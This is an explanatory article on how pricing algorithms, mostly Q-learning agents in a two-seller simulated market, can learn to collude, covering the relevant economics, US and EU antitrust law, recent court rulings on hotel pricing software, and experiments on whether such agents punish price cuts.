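# Proving that a pricing algorithm learned to collude rather than being told to

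## How a pricing algorithm can come to collude

Algorithmic collusion occurs when rival firms' pricing software raises prices above the competitive level. Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, and online marketplaces spread it much further. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing. Older programs follow rules that a programmer wrote, while newer ones can be learning agents, which adjust their behaviour based on the results of their past choices.

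People who fix prices normally have to talk to each other, and US law has worked for well over a century by banning such secret deals, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) recounts. Rivals can also keep prices high without an agreement by watching and responding to each other, which economists call tacit collusion. Two learning agents might come to do this without any human intending it. But a person can also build an agent to keep prices high, or tell it to, and a shopper would see no difference. Telling the two cases apart requires some understanding of how an agent comes to collude, and much of what researchers know about that comes from one very small simulated market.

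### The two-seller market

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes this market as the standard benchmark of the field. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In every period both post a price at the same moment, and each unit costs 1 to make. Customers divide between the sellers according to a "logit" formula, under which a cheaper seller gains customers smoothly instead of taking all of them at once. With the usual settings, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

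q₁ = e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The lone 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing, so if both sellers get greedy, people walk away. Seller 1's profit is its margin times its share, (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

When both sellers charge the competitive price (also called the Nash price), about 1.47, neither can gain in a single round by changing its own price. The monopoly price, about 1.92, maximises their joint profit. Each seller earns 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, about 50% more.

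The collusion index places an outcome between these landmarks, with 0 for the competitive outcome and 1 for the monopoly outcome. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, compute it from prices. Their trained sellers charged 1.775 on average, which gives

(1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.67

Calvano and colleagues put profits into the same formula in place of prices, so two studies can report different values for identical behaviour. Two sellers who both charge 1.775 earn 0.322 each, which gives an index of 0.67 based on price and 0.87 based on profit. The profit index is higher because profit flattens near the monopoly price, so sellers collect most of the gain well before they reach that price.

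### Why high prices do not hold by themselves

Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price, and seller A considers a cut. The demand formula gives these profits for one period:

| Prices | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

If neither firm retaliates against price cuts, each can profit by undercutting a high price. When B charges 1.925, A's best reply is to drop to 1.66. B then earns less than it would under open competition, so it also has reason to cut its price, and further cuts of this kind bring both prices down to 1.47.

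The sums change when the sellers meet again and B reacts. Take the harshest reaction, which game theorists call a grim trigger: B charges 1.925 until A cuts, then charges 1.473 forever. A's cut now brings in an extra 0.075 once and costs 0.114 in every later period. Whether that is a good trade depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit next period. The cut fails to pay if

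0.075 ≤ 0.114 × δ / (1 − δ)

and that holds whenever δ is above roughly 0.4, the threshold Calvano and colleagues also give. Simulations usually set δ at 0.95, so the threat has force to spare. It need not last forever either. A short price war followed by a return to high prices can be enough.

A rule of this kind is a reward-punishment scheme. It keeps prices high while rivals do the same, and responds to a price cut with low prices so that cutting is unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, treat this scheme as what separates collusion from prices that merely happen to be high. They illustrate the distinction with an earlier simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which short-sighted agents with no memory of past actions held back output even more than agents with memory did. An agent without memory cannot punish a price cut,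 so its high prices look more like a failure to find the profitable move than like collusion.

### Q-learning

Most of the experiments use an algorithm called Q-learning. Each seller runs its own copy, which receives only the posted prices and that seller's own profit.

The copy's entire memory is a table. In the standard set-up, each seller chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The "state" is the pair of prices the two sellers posted last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. For each state, the table has one cell for each of the 15 prices the seller could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells in all. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing well from then on. As starting guesses, Calvano and colleagues use what the seller would earn if its rival priced at random forever.

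In each period the program finds the current state, picks a price, and collects the profit. It then revises exactly one cell, the one it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next state]

Here s is the state, p is the price charged, and α is the learning rate, often 0.15, which sets how much each experience changes the estimate.

A made-up example shows how punishment can enter the table without anyone programming it in. Two sellers both charge 1.78 and earn 0.32 each. One of them tries 1.62, a move whose cell in its table holds 6.40, and earns 0.35. But the rival's program responds to the new state with low prices, and the highest value in the row for the next state is only 6.10. The bracketed term in the update formula is therefore 0.35 + 0.95 × 6.10 = 6.15, and the cell falls from 6.40 to 6.36. After enough such updates, the price cut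 has a lower value in the table than staying at 1.78, even though the only profit in the formula is the seller's own.

The seller in that example tried 1.62 because the program sometimes picks a price at random. It needs to do this because a cell it never visits keeps its initial guess. The probability of a random pick in period t is e^(−βt), which falls as training goes on. With β = 0.000004, a value Calvano and colleagues use for their detailed analysis, the program still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

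This learning is very slow, and Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains why it can't simply be sped up. The program updates one cell of its table at a time and must visit each cell repeatedly. While the rival is still pricing at random, the program can't learn about punishment, because a random rival doesn't react to anything. Collusion can form only later, once both programs mostly follow their tables. The whole process takes around a million periods, or 114 years at one period per hour. Frick's own agents replace the table with neural networks, so that one experience also adjusts the estimates for nearby prices, and some runs reached collusion in about 50,000 periods, or six years at the same rate. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cautions that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set real prices. It appeals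 to researchers because they can read every cell of the table.

Calvano and colleagues stop a run once neither seller's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods. Switching off learning and random price choices then leaves each seller with a fixed policy that assigns one price to each of the 225 states. Researchers can look up the policy's price in any state, including states that never came up, or pair it with a seller from a different run.

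### How a collusive rule gets into an agent

The most direct way to make a pricing algorithm collude is to write the rule into it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this as a check on their own experiment. Their rule charged the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and the high price otherwise. They stored it in a table with the same 225 rows and 15 columns that their trained agents used. A hand-written policy can therefore be the same kind of object as a learned one, stored in the same file format.

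A designer can instead leave the rule to training and change what training rewards. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) included the rival's market share in their agent's reward, and the agent quickly moved to a collusive outcome. The reward could also include the rival's profit. If it is the sum of both sellers' profits, the price cut from 1.925 to 1.66 lowers it from 0.675 to 0.612. Undercutting then brings the agent no gain even in a single round, so high prices hold without punishment.

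Training examples are a third way a pricing algorithm can come to collude. The agents in this case are usually language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can read a market report and answer with a price. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o given extra training on only 400 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game about cooperating or defecting. Although the examples were not about pricing, the two versions charged 1.73 and 1.64 in the two-seller market, where the original model charged 1.84 under the same instructions. The experiment was small, with three runs per pairing, and these examples lowered prices, but examples chosen with the opposite aim could probably raise them.

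The same experiment also varied the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with its task. The original model charged that 1.84 when the prompt told it to safeguard long-run profit. It charged 1.53 when the prompt encouraged exploration and stated that undercutting a rival brings in more sales. Q-learning agents lack this sensitivity to wording, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes, because they choose prices from a table of numbers, which can't take written instructions.

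That leaves learning by trial and error from the agent's own profit, as described in the previous section. Calvano and colleagues report that agents they had "not designed or instructed to collude" charged high prices and backed them with punishment.

Collusion is *instructed* when a person specified it through the code, reward, training examples or prompt, and *discovered* when it arose in training although none of these specified it.

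### A designer who knows which settings raise prices

These definitions sort the clear cases, but they are harder to apply when the designer has read the research. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso varied the number of prices their agents could choose from, keeping the amount of training fixed. The collusion index averaged 0.64 with 15 prices and 0.23 with 200. Suppose a designer knows this and picks 15. The code contains no threshold or punishment, and the reward is the firm's own profit. Nothing in the software specifies collusion, so any collusion counts as discovered under the definition, even though the designer chose it, or at least chose to make it likely. A colleague who copied the number 15 from a tutorial would have shipped an identical program, so no test of the program can show which of them knew the effect of that choice.

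In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of an algorithm's settings as a game between designers. Each designer chooses a learning rate, a discount factor and how often the algorithm picks a price at random. They simulated all million pairings of 1,000 possible choices. When each designer's settings were the best reply to the other's, prices were noisy and only slightly above competitive levels. Strongly collusive prices required pairs of settings that no designer would choose when acting alone. They conclude that such prices are explicit collusion, carried out by designers through the settings.

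The argument depends heavily on scoring a designer by average profit over all 40,000 rounds, including losses from random picks early on. A firm that trains its agent in a simulator before release avoids those losses in the market. Carissimo and colleagues reply that exploring without losses is unrealistic, because a simulator trains the agent against opponents it will not meet in the market.

There is also evidence that a designer acting alone can have reason to favour settings that keep prices up. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler market in which learning always ends at the competitive price and the only choice is how fast to learn. In its worked example, a firm facing a rival that learns at speed 1 does best at speed 0.91. If the firm's own price fell faster, the rival's program would learn to cut faster too, and the profitable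 period of high prices would end sooner. In markets where undercutting gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, faster learning is always more profitable. But where slower learning is more profitable, a firm can prolong high prices out of self-interest alone, without contacting anyone.

The settings alone don't reveal whether designers coordinated, though they may give a hint. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), firms choose how often their agents pick prices at random, and in one equilibrium the agents do so more often than would maximise the firms' joint profit. Rates that exactly match the joint optimum would therefore be a reason to suspect coordination.

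*Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* (Meylahn and den Boer, 2022) presents an algorithm nearer the instructed end of the range. It proves that two copies of the algorithm will reach the prices that maximise joint revenue whenever that benefits both firms, and that the algorithm settles on a best reply against an ordinary competitor of a certain class. The algorithm learns the price level from market data, but it is designed to collude with its own copy, so this is instructed collusion even though no line of code specifies a price.

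Different routes to collusion can produce similar policies, so one finding will seldom settle which route an agent took. An investigator can measure how strongly a finding favours one account over another with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding under the first account divided by its probability under the second. If a pattern appears in 90% of agents that discovered collusion and in 30% of agents that were instructed to collude, the ratio is 3 in favour of discovery. A pattern equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and favours neither account.

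## What the law requires to be proved

In US antitrust law, a case about high prices usually depends on whether competing firms agreed to charge them. This is a separate question from whether their software discovered collusion or a person told it to collude. Firms can be liable even if their software discovered the collusion, and they can escape liability when one of them programmed its software to collude.

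### Agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read the three words together as requiring an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals ruling on hotel-pricing software, the Third Circuit repeated the usual tests for an agreement, which are a "unity of purpose", a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The agreement does not have to be signed, and a plaintiff may rely entirely on circumstantial evidence to prove it. If competitors did agree to fix prices, the agreement is illegal "per se", meaning the court will not hear arguments that it had benefits. Courts judge most other restraints under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

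High prices on their own are lawful, and so is tacit collusion. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes a sequence in which firms communicate, then adopt a reward-punishment scheme, and then charge high prices. US law prohibits only the communication. Although the scheme is what harms customers, courts have practical reasons for not prohibiting it. If two petrol stations raise their prices on the same morning, wholesale petrol may have gone up, or one station may have accepted the other's invitation to collude. The prices look the same either way, and a court can't observe what the managers were thinking. Even if it could, it would struggle to find a remedy. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

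Judges look for signs that competitors communicated. Harrington finds that when plaintiffs persuaded a court that firms had not acted independently, they almost always had evidence of some overt act of communication. Two Q-learning agents that receive only posted prices and their own profits exchange no messages, so they leave no such evidence.

### What a plaintiff must show, and when

A private plaintiff first has to survive a motion to dismiss. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit alleging that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories, because the plaintiffs had described parallel conduct and asserted a conspiracy without enough facts to suggest one. A complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. They need not make it probable, only raise a reasonable expectation that discovery, the stage when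 each side must hand over documents, will produce evidence of an agreement.

This first hurdle matters a great deal for learned collusion because a plaintiff must clear it before seeing the software. Outsiders can collect market prices and public statements, but they normally have no right to the code, the training logs or a frozen policy until the judge lets the case go forward.

To show agreement, plaintiffs who allege parallel pricing add what courts call "plus factors", facts that make agreement a better explanation than independent choice. The Third Circuit names three, though its list is open-ended: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as signs that rivals exchanged assurances.

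A learned reward-punishment scheme is hard to classify under these factors. The Third Circuit defines conduct against self-interest as conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market. An agent that charges 1.925 in the two-seller market when it could earn more this period at 1.66 seems to meet that definition, but it gives up the extra profit because its rival would retaliate, which is ordinary tacit collusion. Courts have faced the same problem in markets with a few large sellers, where motive and self-sacrifice may show only that the sellers watch each other. In those markets courts rely mostly on the third factor, and two independently trained agents would not produce that kind of evidence.

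After discovery, the defendants can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. To defeat that motion, the plaintiff needs evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the firms acted independently. Evidence that fits independent conduct just as well as conspiracy is not enough. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), where American television makers accused Japanese rivals of a long conspiracy to sell below cost.

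At a civil trial, the plaintiff must show that an agreement is more likely than not, and a plaintiff who wins collects three times the damages. In a criminal case, the Justice Department must prove the agreement beyond reasonable doubt, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that a criminal antitrust offence requires intent. In price-fixing cases, lower courts generally accept proof that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement as enough. Prosecutors must therefore identify a person who knew about the agreement, which they cannot do from a table of learned prices.

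### Concerted practices in the EU

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices". The EU's Court of Justice uses the second term for coordination that falls short of an agreement, where firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Tacit collusion can still be lawful, because a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

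The court applied these ideas to software in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared online booking system called E-TURAS. In 2009 the system's administrator used its internal mailbox to send the agencies a message about capping online discounts at 3%. The software then made larger discounts harder to give. No agency had to reply, and there was no evidence that they had discussed the cap with each other.

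The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part. The authority first had to prove that the agency knew, and proof that the administrator had sent the message was not enough by itself. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap, by reporting it to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as proof that it had regularly given discounts above the cap.

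*Eturas* would apply to a firm that learns its software supplier is coordinating prices and carries on. It is much less useful against separate agents that learned to collude, since there is no message to know about and no scheme to renounce. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) treats self-learning pricing software as a gap in Article 101 because firms may enable coordination unwittingly.

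### Agreement and instruction are separate questions

A firm accused of collusion may answer that its pricing algorithm learned to collude by itself. How much that defense helps depends on whether the firm agreed on anything with its competitors.

| | A person instructed the collusion | The software discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals agreed** | Two sellers agree on a price and program it in. Showing that the software learned would help the sellers. The plaintiff or prosecutor must prove the agreement. | Rivals agree to let learning software set their prices. Showing that it learned helps them little. The plaintiff or prosecutor must prove the agreement. |
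| **No agreement** | One firm programs its software to follow rivals' prices. Under section 1 the firm does not need the defence. Under other laws it might, and there the regulator must prove its case. | Each firm trains its own agent and prices rise. Showing that the agents learned helps the firms most, but the plaintiff still has to prove an agreement. |

The top-left case is a familiar cartel using new tools. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to such a conspiracy in 2015. If conspirators could persuade a court that training had produced the pricing rule, the code would no longer be evidence of their agreement, but messages between them still would be.

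In the top-right case, the software did learn to collude, but the firms can still lose. Judge Bea (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" violate section 1 if they agreed among themselves to abide by a third party's price recommendations. That would be true even if each hotel remained free to reject a recommendation and did not know in advance what the prices would be. The defence that the software learned to collude can still help in some cases. Rivals who agreed only to buy the same program could say that they never agreed to follow its prices, and might get a rule-of-reason analysis instead of automatic condemnation. In a criminal case, they could say that they had not expected prices to rise.

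In the bottom-left case, a firm can admit that it instructed its software and still not breach section 1. It may write a rule that matches every rival's price increase and responds to every cut, provided that it does so alone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also use a separate statute against unfair methods of competition. It has done so against Amazon over Project Nessie, an algorithm that the FTC alleges raised prices where it predicted that other shops would follow. Sethi reports in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that the claim survived a motion to dismiss, but that the court treated Nessie as one firm's own practice, for which the FTC must also show anticompetitive intent. In a case like that, it would help the firm to show that the algorithm learned its pricing strategy by itself.

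Harrington's own example belongs in the bottom right. Two managers each buy a learning program without knowing that the other has done so, and neither understands how it works. Profits seem slightly lower at first, but eventually prices rise, and profits with them. Both managers are pleased and decide separately to keep the software. Harrington argues that there is no violation, because the managers neither communicated nor foresaw the result. He also doubts that a court would accept that the programs themselves could have a meeting of minds. Even someone who believes that a program can understand things would have to show that each one charged a high price on the understanding that the other would too.

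Harrington quotes some practitioners who disagree, arguing that software "is always a product of its programmers", who could have programmed it to comply. He replies that the Sherman Act bars software agents, like managers, from exchanging messages but allows both to coordinate through prices alone.

Proof that a pricing algorithm learned to collude does not rule out an agreement by its owner. It is evidence against an agreement only to the extent that conspirators usually program their algorithms to collude instead of leaving it to training. But it does rebut a plaintiff whose only argument for an agreement is that nobody could have arrived at such a pricing rule by accident.

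### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Federal appeals courts have twice considered Cendyn's hotel pricing software. Cendyn's main product, GuestRev, uses a hotel's room prices and occupancy to recommend new prices at least daily. Hotels can have the prices uploaded automatically, and staff need special permission to override them. Cendyn advertises that its clients accept 90% of the recommendations.

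In *Gibson*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued on two claims. The first was that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. The second was that the licence contracts between Cendyn and each hotel together raised prices. The trial judge dismissed both. The plaintiffs dropped the first claim on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit had to assume that the hotels had not agreed with each other.

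On that assumption, the plaintiffs lost. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over a decade, and Judge Bea treated their choices as parallel conduct, which would be lawful even if each hotel knew what the others had bought. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm that several hotels hire. They might all learn that guests like to sleep late and start charging for late check-out, but each would still want to take customers from the others. The licences required hotels to pay for the software and left them free to set their own prices.

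Two footnotes limit the ruling. The judge wrote that the analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information among its customers, which the plaintiffs had not alleged. The court also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it hands binding control of its prices to someone else. Letting an agent set prices with no human review is similar to handing over control in this way. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

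*Cornish-Adebiyi* involved the same software at casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The trial judge dismissed the complaint as too similar to the one in Nevada, but the Third Circuit reversed on 29 July 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let algorithmic price-fixing claims survive a motion to dismiss.

These plaintiffs had kept their claim that the hotels agreed with each other. They also alleged that the software used each hotel's private, real-time data in the recommendations it gave to competitors, and that every hotel knew this. According to state figures they cited, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. A Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.

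The Third Circuit gave particular weight to the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel with an empty room loses a guest's gambling revenue as well as the room rate, so falling occupancy should have led at least one hotel to cut prices. Keeping prices high would make sense only if each hotel knew the others would not undercut it. This supported an inference of collusion, and the judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation".

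The simulations illustrate another explanation, in which a hotel, or a learning agent working for it, keeps its rates up because rivals have responded to past cuts by cutting their own rates. That would be tacit collusion without an agreement. Omitting this explanation may not matter at this stage, because the inference only has to be plausible and the plaintiffs also alleged an exchange of private data. At summary judgment, the plaintiffs will need evidence that tends to rule out tacit collusion. The Third Circuit noted that they will face a higher burden and said it was drawing no conclusions about how the software works.

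The software's capacity to learn came up once, and it helped the plaintiffs. The hotels had pointed out that they adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018, which made coordination look unlikely. The court answered that AI-driven tools adapt to new data, so collusion could have begun years after a hotel signed up, once enough competitors were supplying information. A defendant who stresses how much its software learned therefore weakens the argument that staggered adoption dates show there was no collusion.

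Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the Third and Ninth Circuits that the Supreme Court might take up. The conflict is narrower than the opposite results suggest, because the Ninth Circuit ruled on licence contracts with no agreement among the hotels and no alleged pooling of data, while the plaintiffs in the Third Circuit alleged both an agreement and pooling. Neither court had to decide whether separate agents that learn from public prices can form an agreement.

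### What the new state laws change

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Using or distributing one is unlawful as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or when a person coerces someone else into adopting the recommended price. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* points out that courts will have to define coercion because the law does not.

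Read literally, the definition covers textbook Q-learning if two sellers use it, since the rival's last price is competitor data. But the sellers would still have to conspire or coerce to violate the law. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* concludes that the law may not reach any conduct that was previously lawful. According to a legislative analysis quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, businesses with "their own proprietary pricing tools remain unaffected", so the law is not aimed at two firms that separately train their own agents.

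AB 325 may have more effect through its pleading rule, which applies to every Cartwright Act case. A complaint now needs only facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and need not include facts that tend to exclude independent action. This makes it easier for plaintiffs to reach discovery, where they can obtain the algorithm's code and training records. The rule covers only complaints, so it does not reduce what plaintiffs must prove later in the case.

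New York went further, but only for housing. Under its law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, a residential landlord who knowingly or recklessly uses certain algorithms to set rents is treated as having entered an unlawful agreement. Because using the algorithm in this way counts as the agreement, a landlord gains little by showing that the software arrived at the high rents by itself. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) reports several lawsuits challenging New York's new pricing laws on constitutional and other grounds.

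A federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025, would presume an agreement when companies share competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. It was with the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2026, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026). This presumption would help plaintiffs in a case like *Cornish-Adebiyi*, but it would not apply to agents that share no private data.

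### Proposals to ban learned collusion itself

Harrington would close the gap with a per se ban on pricing algorithms that have certain properties, whatever the firm knew or intended. Courts settled for policing communication because they could not observe a manager's strategy, but they can, at least in principle, observe a program's. An investigator would prove a violation by reading the code or, where the code of a learning program reveals too little, by feeding the program data and observing the prices it sets.

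In a toy market with two firms and two possible prices, the banned property is basing a price on the rival's past prices. An algorithm could still charge either price, but it could not punish the rival for what it charged before. Harrington doesn't suggest this rule for real markets, where firms have good reasons to respond to competitors. He suggests judging any proposed ban by its likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more likely the ban is to catch a collusive algorithm than a competitive one.

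Even a test with a high ratio may flag mostly competitive programs. Suppose a test flags 90% of collusive programs and 5% of competitive ones, for a ratio of 18, and one program in 100 is collusive. Among 10,000 programs, the test flags 90 collusive ones and 495 competitive ones, so about 85% of the programs it flags are competitive. Regulators could reduce the problem by testing only in markets where prices already look suspicious. But if the same features make collusion possible and pricing software useful, no version of the ban will have a good ratio, and Harrington concedes that his approach would then be empty.

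Sethi argues that no new prohibition is necessary. On this view, tacit collusion is lawful only because courts can't identify it reliably or stop it without doing more harm than good. Software removes both obstacles, since experts can test an algorithm and a judge can order a firm to stop using it without dictating prices. Deploying a collusive algorithm would then be the extra element that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful "tacit agreement". Such an agreement would require neither shared intent nor private data.

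Under Sethi's scheme, whether an algorithm was told to collude or learned to do so affects only which test experts use. If someone wrote the program to follow rivals, experts would read its code. If the program is a learning agent, they would run it in a simulated market to see whether it regularly arrives at rewards and punishments. For a shared service such as Cendyn's, they would check whether subscribers' average price rises as more firms join. Showing that the algorithm learned to collude by itself would not be a defence, and the plaintiff might even base its case on that fact.

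Courts would have to overcome several objections to find that learned collusion violates the Sherman Act. Sethi acknowledges that most scholars think the Act doesn't cover it, and *Gibson* reaffirmed that even consciously parallel conduct is lawful. A judge could also agree with the economics and still think that a "conspiracy" requires people who conspired. Liability could also be unfair, because a firm can check its software before release, and the software can then learn different behavior by competing with a rival it had not encountered before.

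Sethi also claims that targeting these algorithms would generate no error costs, meaning it would not deter useful conduct. That is hard to accept for learning agents, because a simulation's result depends on how it is set up. The agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, for instance, colluded much less when they had more prices to choose from. The plaintiff's expert and the firm's expert could each choose a defensible number of prices and report opposite results for the same learning algorithm.

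## Experiments: do learning sellers punish price cuts?

High prices alone do not amount to collusion, so researchers test trained sellers by making one cut its price and watching how the other responds. In the best-known experiment, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning agents responded to a cut by charging low prices for a few periods, then returned to high ones. They concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts. Other researchers have since reproduced this pattern, but several of them doubt that it is punishment.

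### The forced-deviation test

Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which random pricing dies out, with 1,000 pairs of sellers for each. The average collusion index, computed from profits, was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all combinations. In the combination they examined most closely, the average was 0.85, and about 64% of pairs settled on constant prices, often with one seller charging slightly more than the other. The remaining pairs cycled through prices, usually repeating every two periods.

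The first check was whether high prices appeared only where punishment could work. Agents with no memory of past prices earned little more than competitive profits, and impatient agents did little better. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and 0.12 of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the grid.

The researchers then use a forced-deviation test to observe the response directly. They freeze both policies and let the sellers charge their usual prices. For one period, they force one seller to charge the price that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. After that, both sellers follow their own tables again.

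When one seller in a pair that had settled at 1.78 was forced to cut its price, its rival cut by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices were usually back to normal after five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut earned 3–4% less discounted profit on average, and the cut was profitable in fewer than 5% of cases. No pair learned a grim trigger, a strategy that responds to a price cut by never returning to high prices. Sellers price at random for much of their training, so a pair using that strategy would have spent most of its training in a price war.

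Calvano and colleagues found that after a small forced price cut, both sellers went even lower in the next period before raising their prices again. This further drop is consistent with punishment, but would not be explained by a stable system simply returning to where it was after a disturbance. They also found that settings with harsher punishments produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. The pattern also appeared with three sellers, whose punishments tended to be longer and harsher, although the profit index fell to 0.64.

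### Sellers who take turns

Real pricing programs rarely update simultaneously. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) therefore had two Q-learning agents take turns setting prices, each responding only to its rival's current price. The products were identical and cost nothing to make, and every customer bought from the cheaper seller.

Undercutting raises short-run profit much more here than in the logit market. At the monopoly price of 0.5, each seller earns 0.125 per period. If sellers can only choose multiples of 1/6, one that drops its price to 1/3 takes every customer and earns 0.222 per period, or 78% more, until its rival moves. In the logit market, the best cut from the monopoly price raises profit by only 22%.

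Klein counted an outcome as a collusive equilibrium only if profits were above a competitive benchmark and neither seller could have earned more by switching to any other policy while its rival's stayed the same. The alternatives included long plans that lead through prices the pair never normally charges. When the sellers had few prices to choose from, they often met this standard, and they punished price cuts. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they undercut each other step by step until one raised its price back up. Average prices in the cycles were still above the competitive benchmark, but a seller could generally have earned more with a different policy.

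Klein's results show that independent Q-learning agents can discover collusion as economists strictly define it, at least in a small market. It is harder to tell whether agents in the standard two-seller market do too, partly because high prices can also result from poor learning.

### High prices without punishment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion "genuine" when sellers keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, and "spurious" when they have failed to notice that a cut would raise their profits. They were responding to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose agents charged high prices even without memory.

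They traced the difference to how the agents explore. In their experiment, two sellers offered identical products that cost 1 to make, and customers would pay up to 2. Memoryless agents that started with neutral estimates of what each price would earn and explored by picking prices at random ended up at about 1.07, the lowest price on the grid above cost. Other agents started with estimates that were far too high and never picked at random. Each price they tried earned less than estimated, so they lowered its estimate and moved on to another, until the estimates matched what they were earning. These agents stopped exploring at prices well above cost.

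The forced-deviation test distinguished the two kinds of high price. Patient agents that had a memory and had explored at random responded to a price cut by charging low prices. Agents with inflated starting guesses did not respond this way if they had no memory or cared almost nothing about the future.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, work out how learners without memory can keep cooperating. In their main example, two players each have $2, which they may invest in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, just as a seller earns more by undercutting in a single round of a pricing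 game.

Suppose two memoryless Q-learning agents are both investing. One tries keeping its money, gets $3.80, and soon switches. The other now gets only $1.80 from investing, so it switches too. Both then earn $2 per round. Because they keep their money in nearly every round, their estimates of what that earns fall quickly. They rarely invest, so their estimates for investing stay close to what joint investment used to pay. Investing soon looks better again, and both return to it. The cycle repeats without either agent responding to what the other did.

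Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling", because the two agents' mistakes become linked even though they experiment independently. Enough experimentation breaks the link. For agents that start with the same estimates, cooperation can last only if the share of random choices is below

1 − √((2 − g) / g)

which is 67% when g is 1.8 and 18% when g is 1.2. The same mechanism, they show, can sustain high prices in the market that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied.

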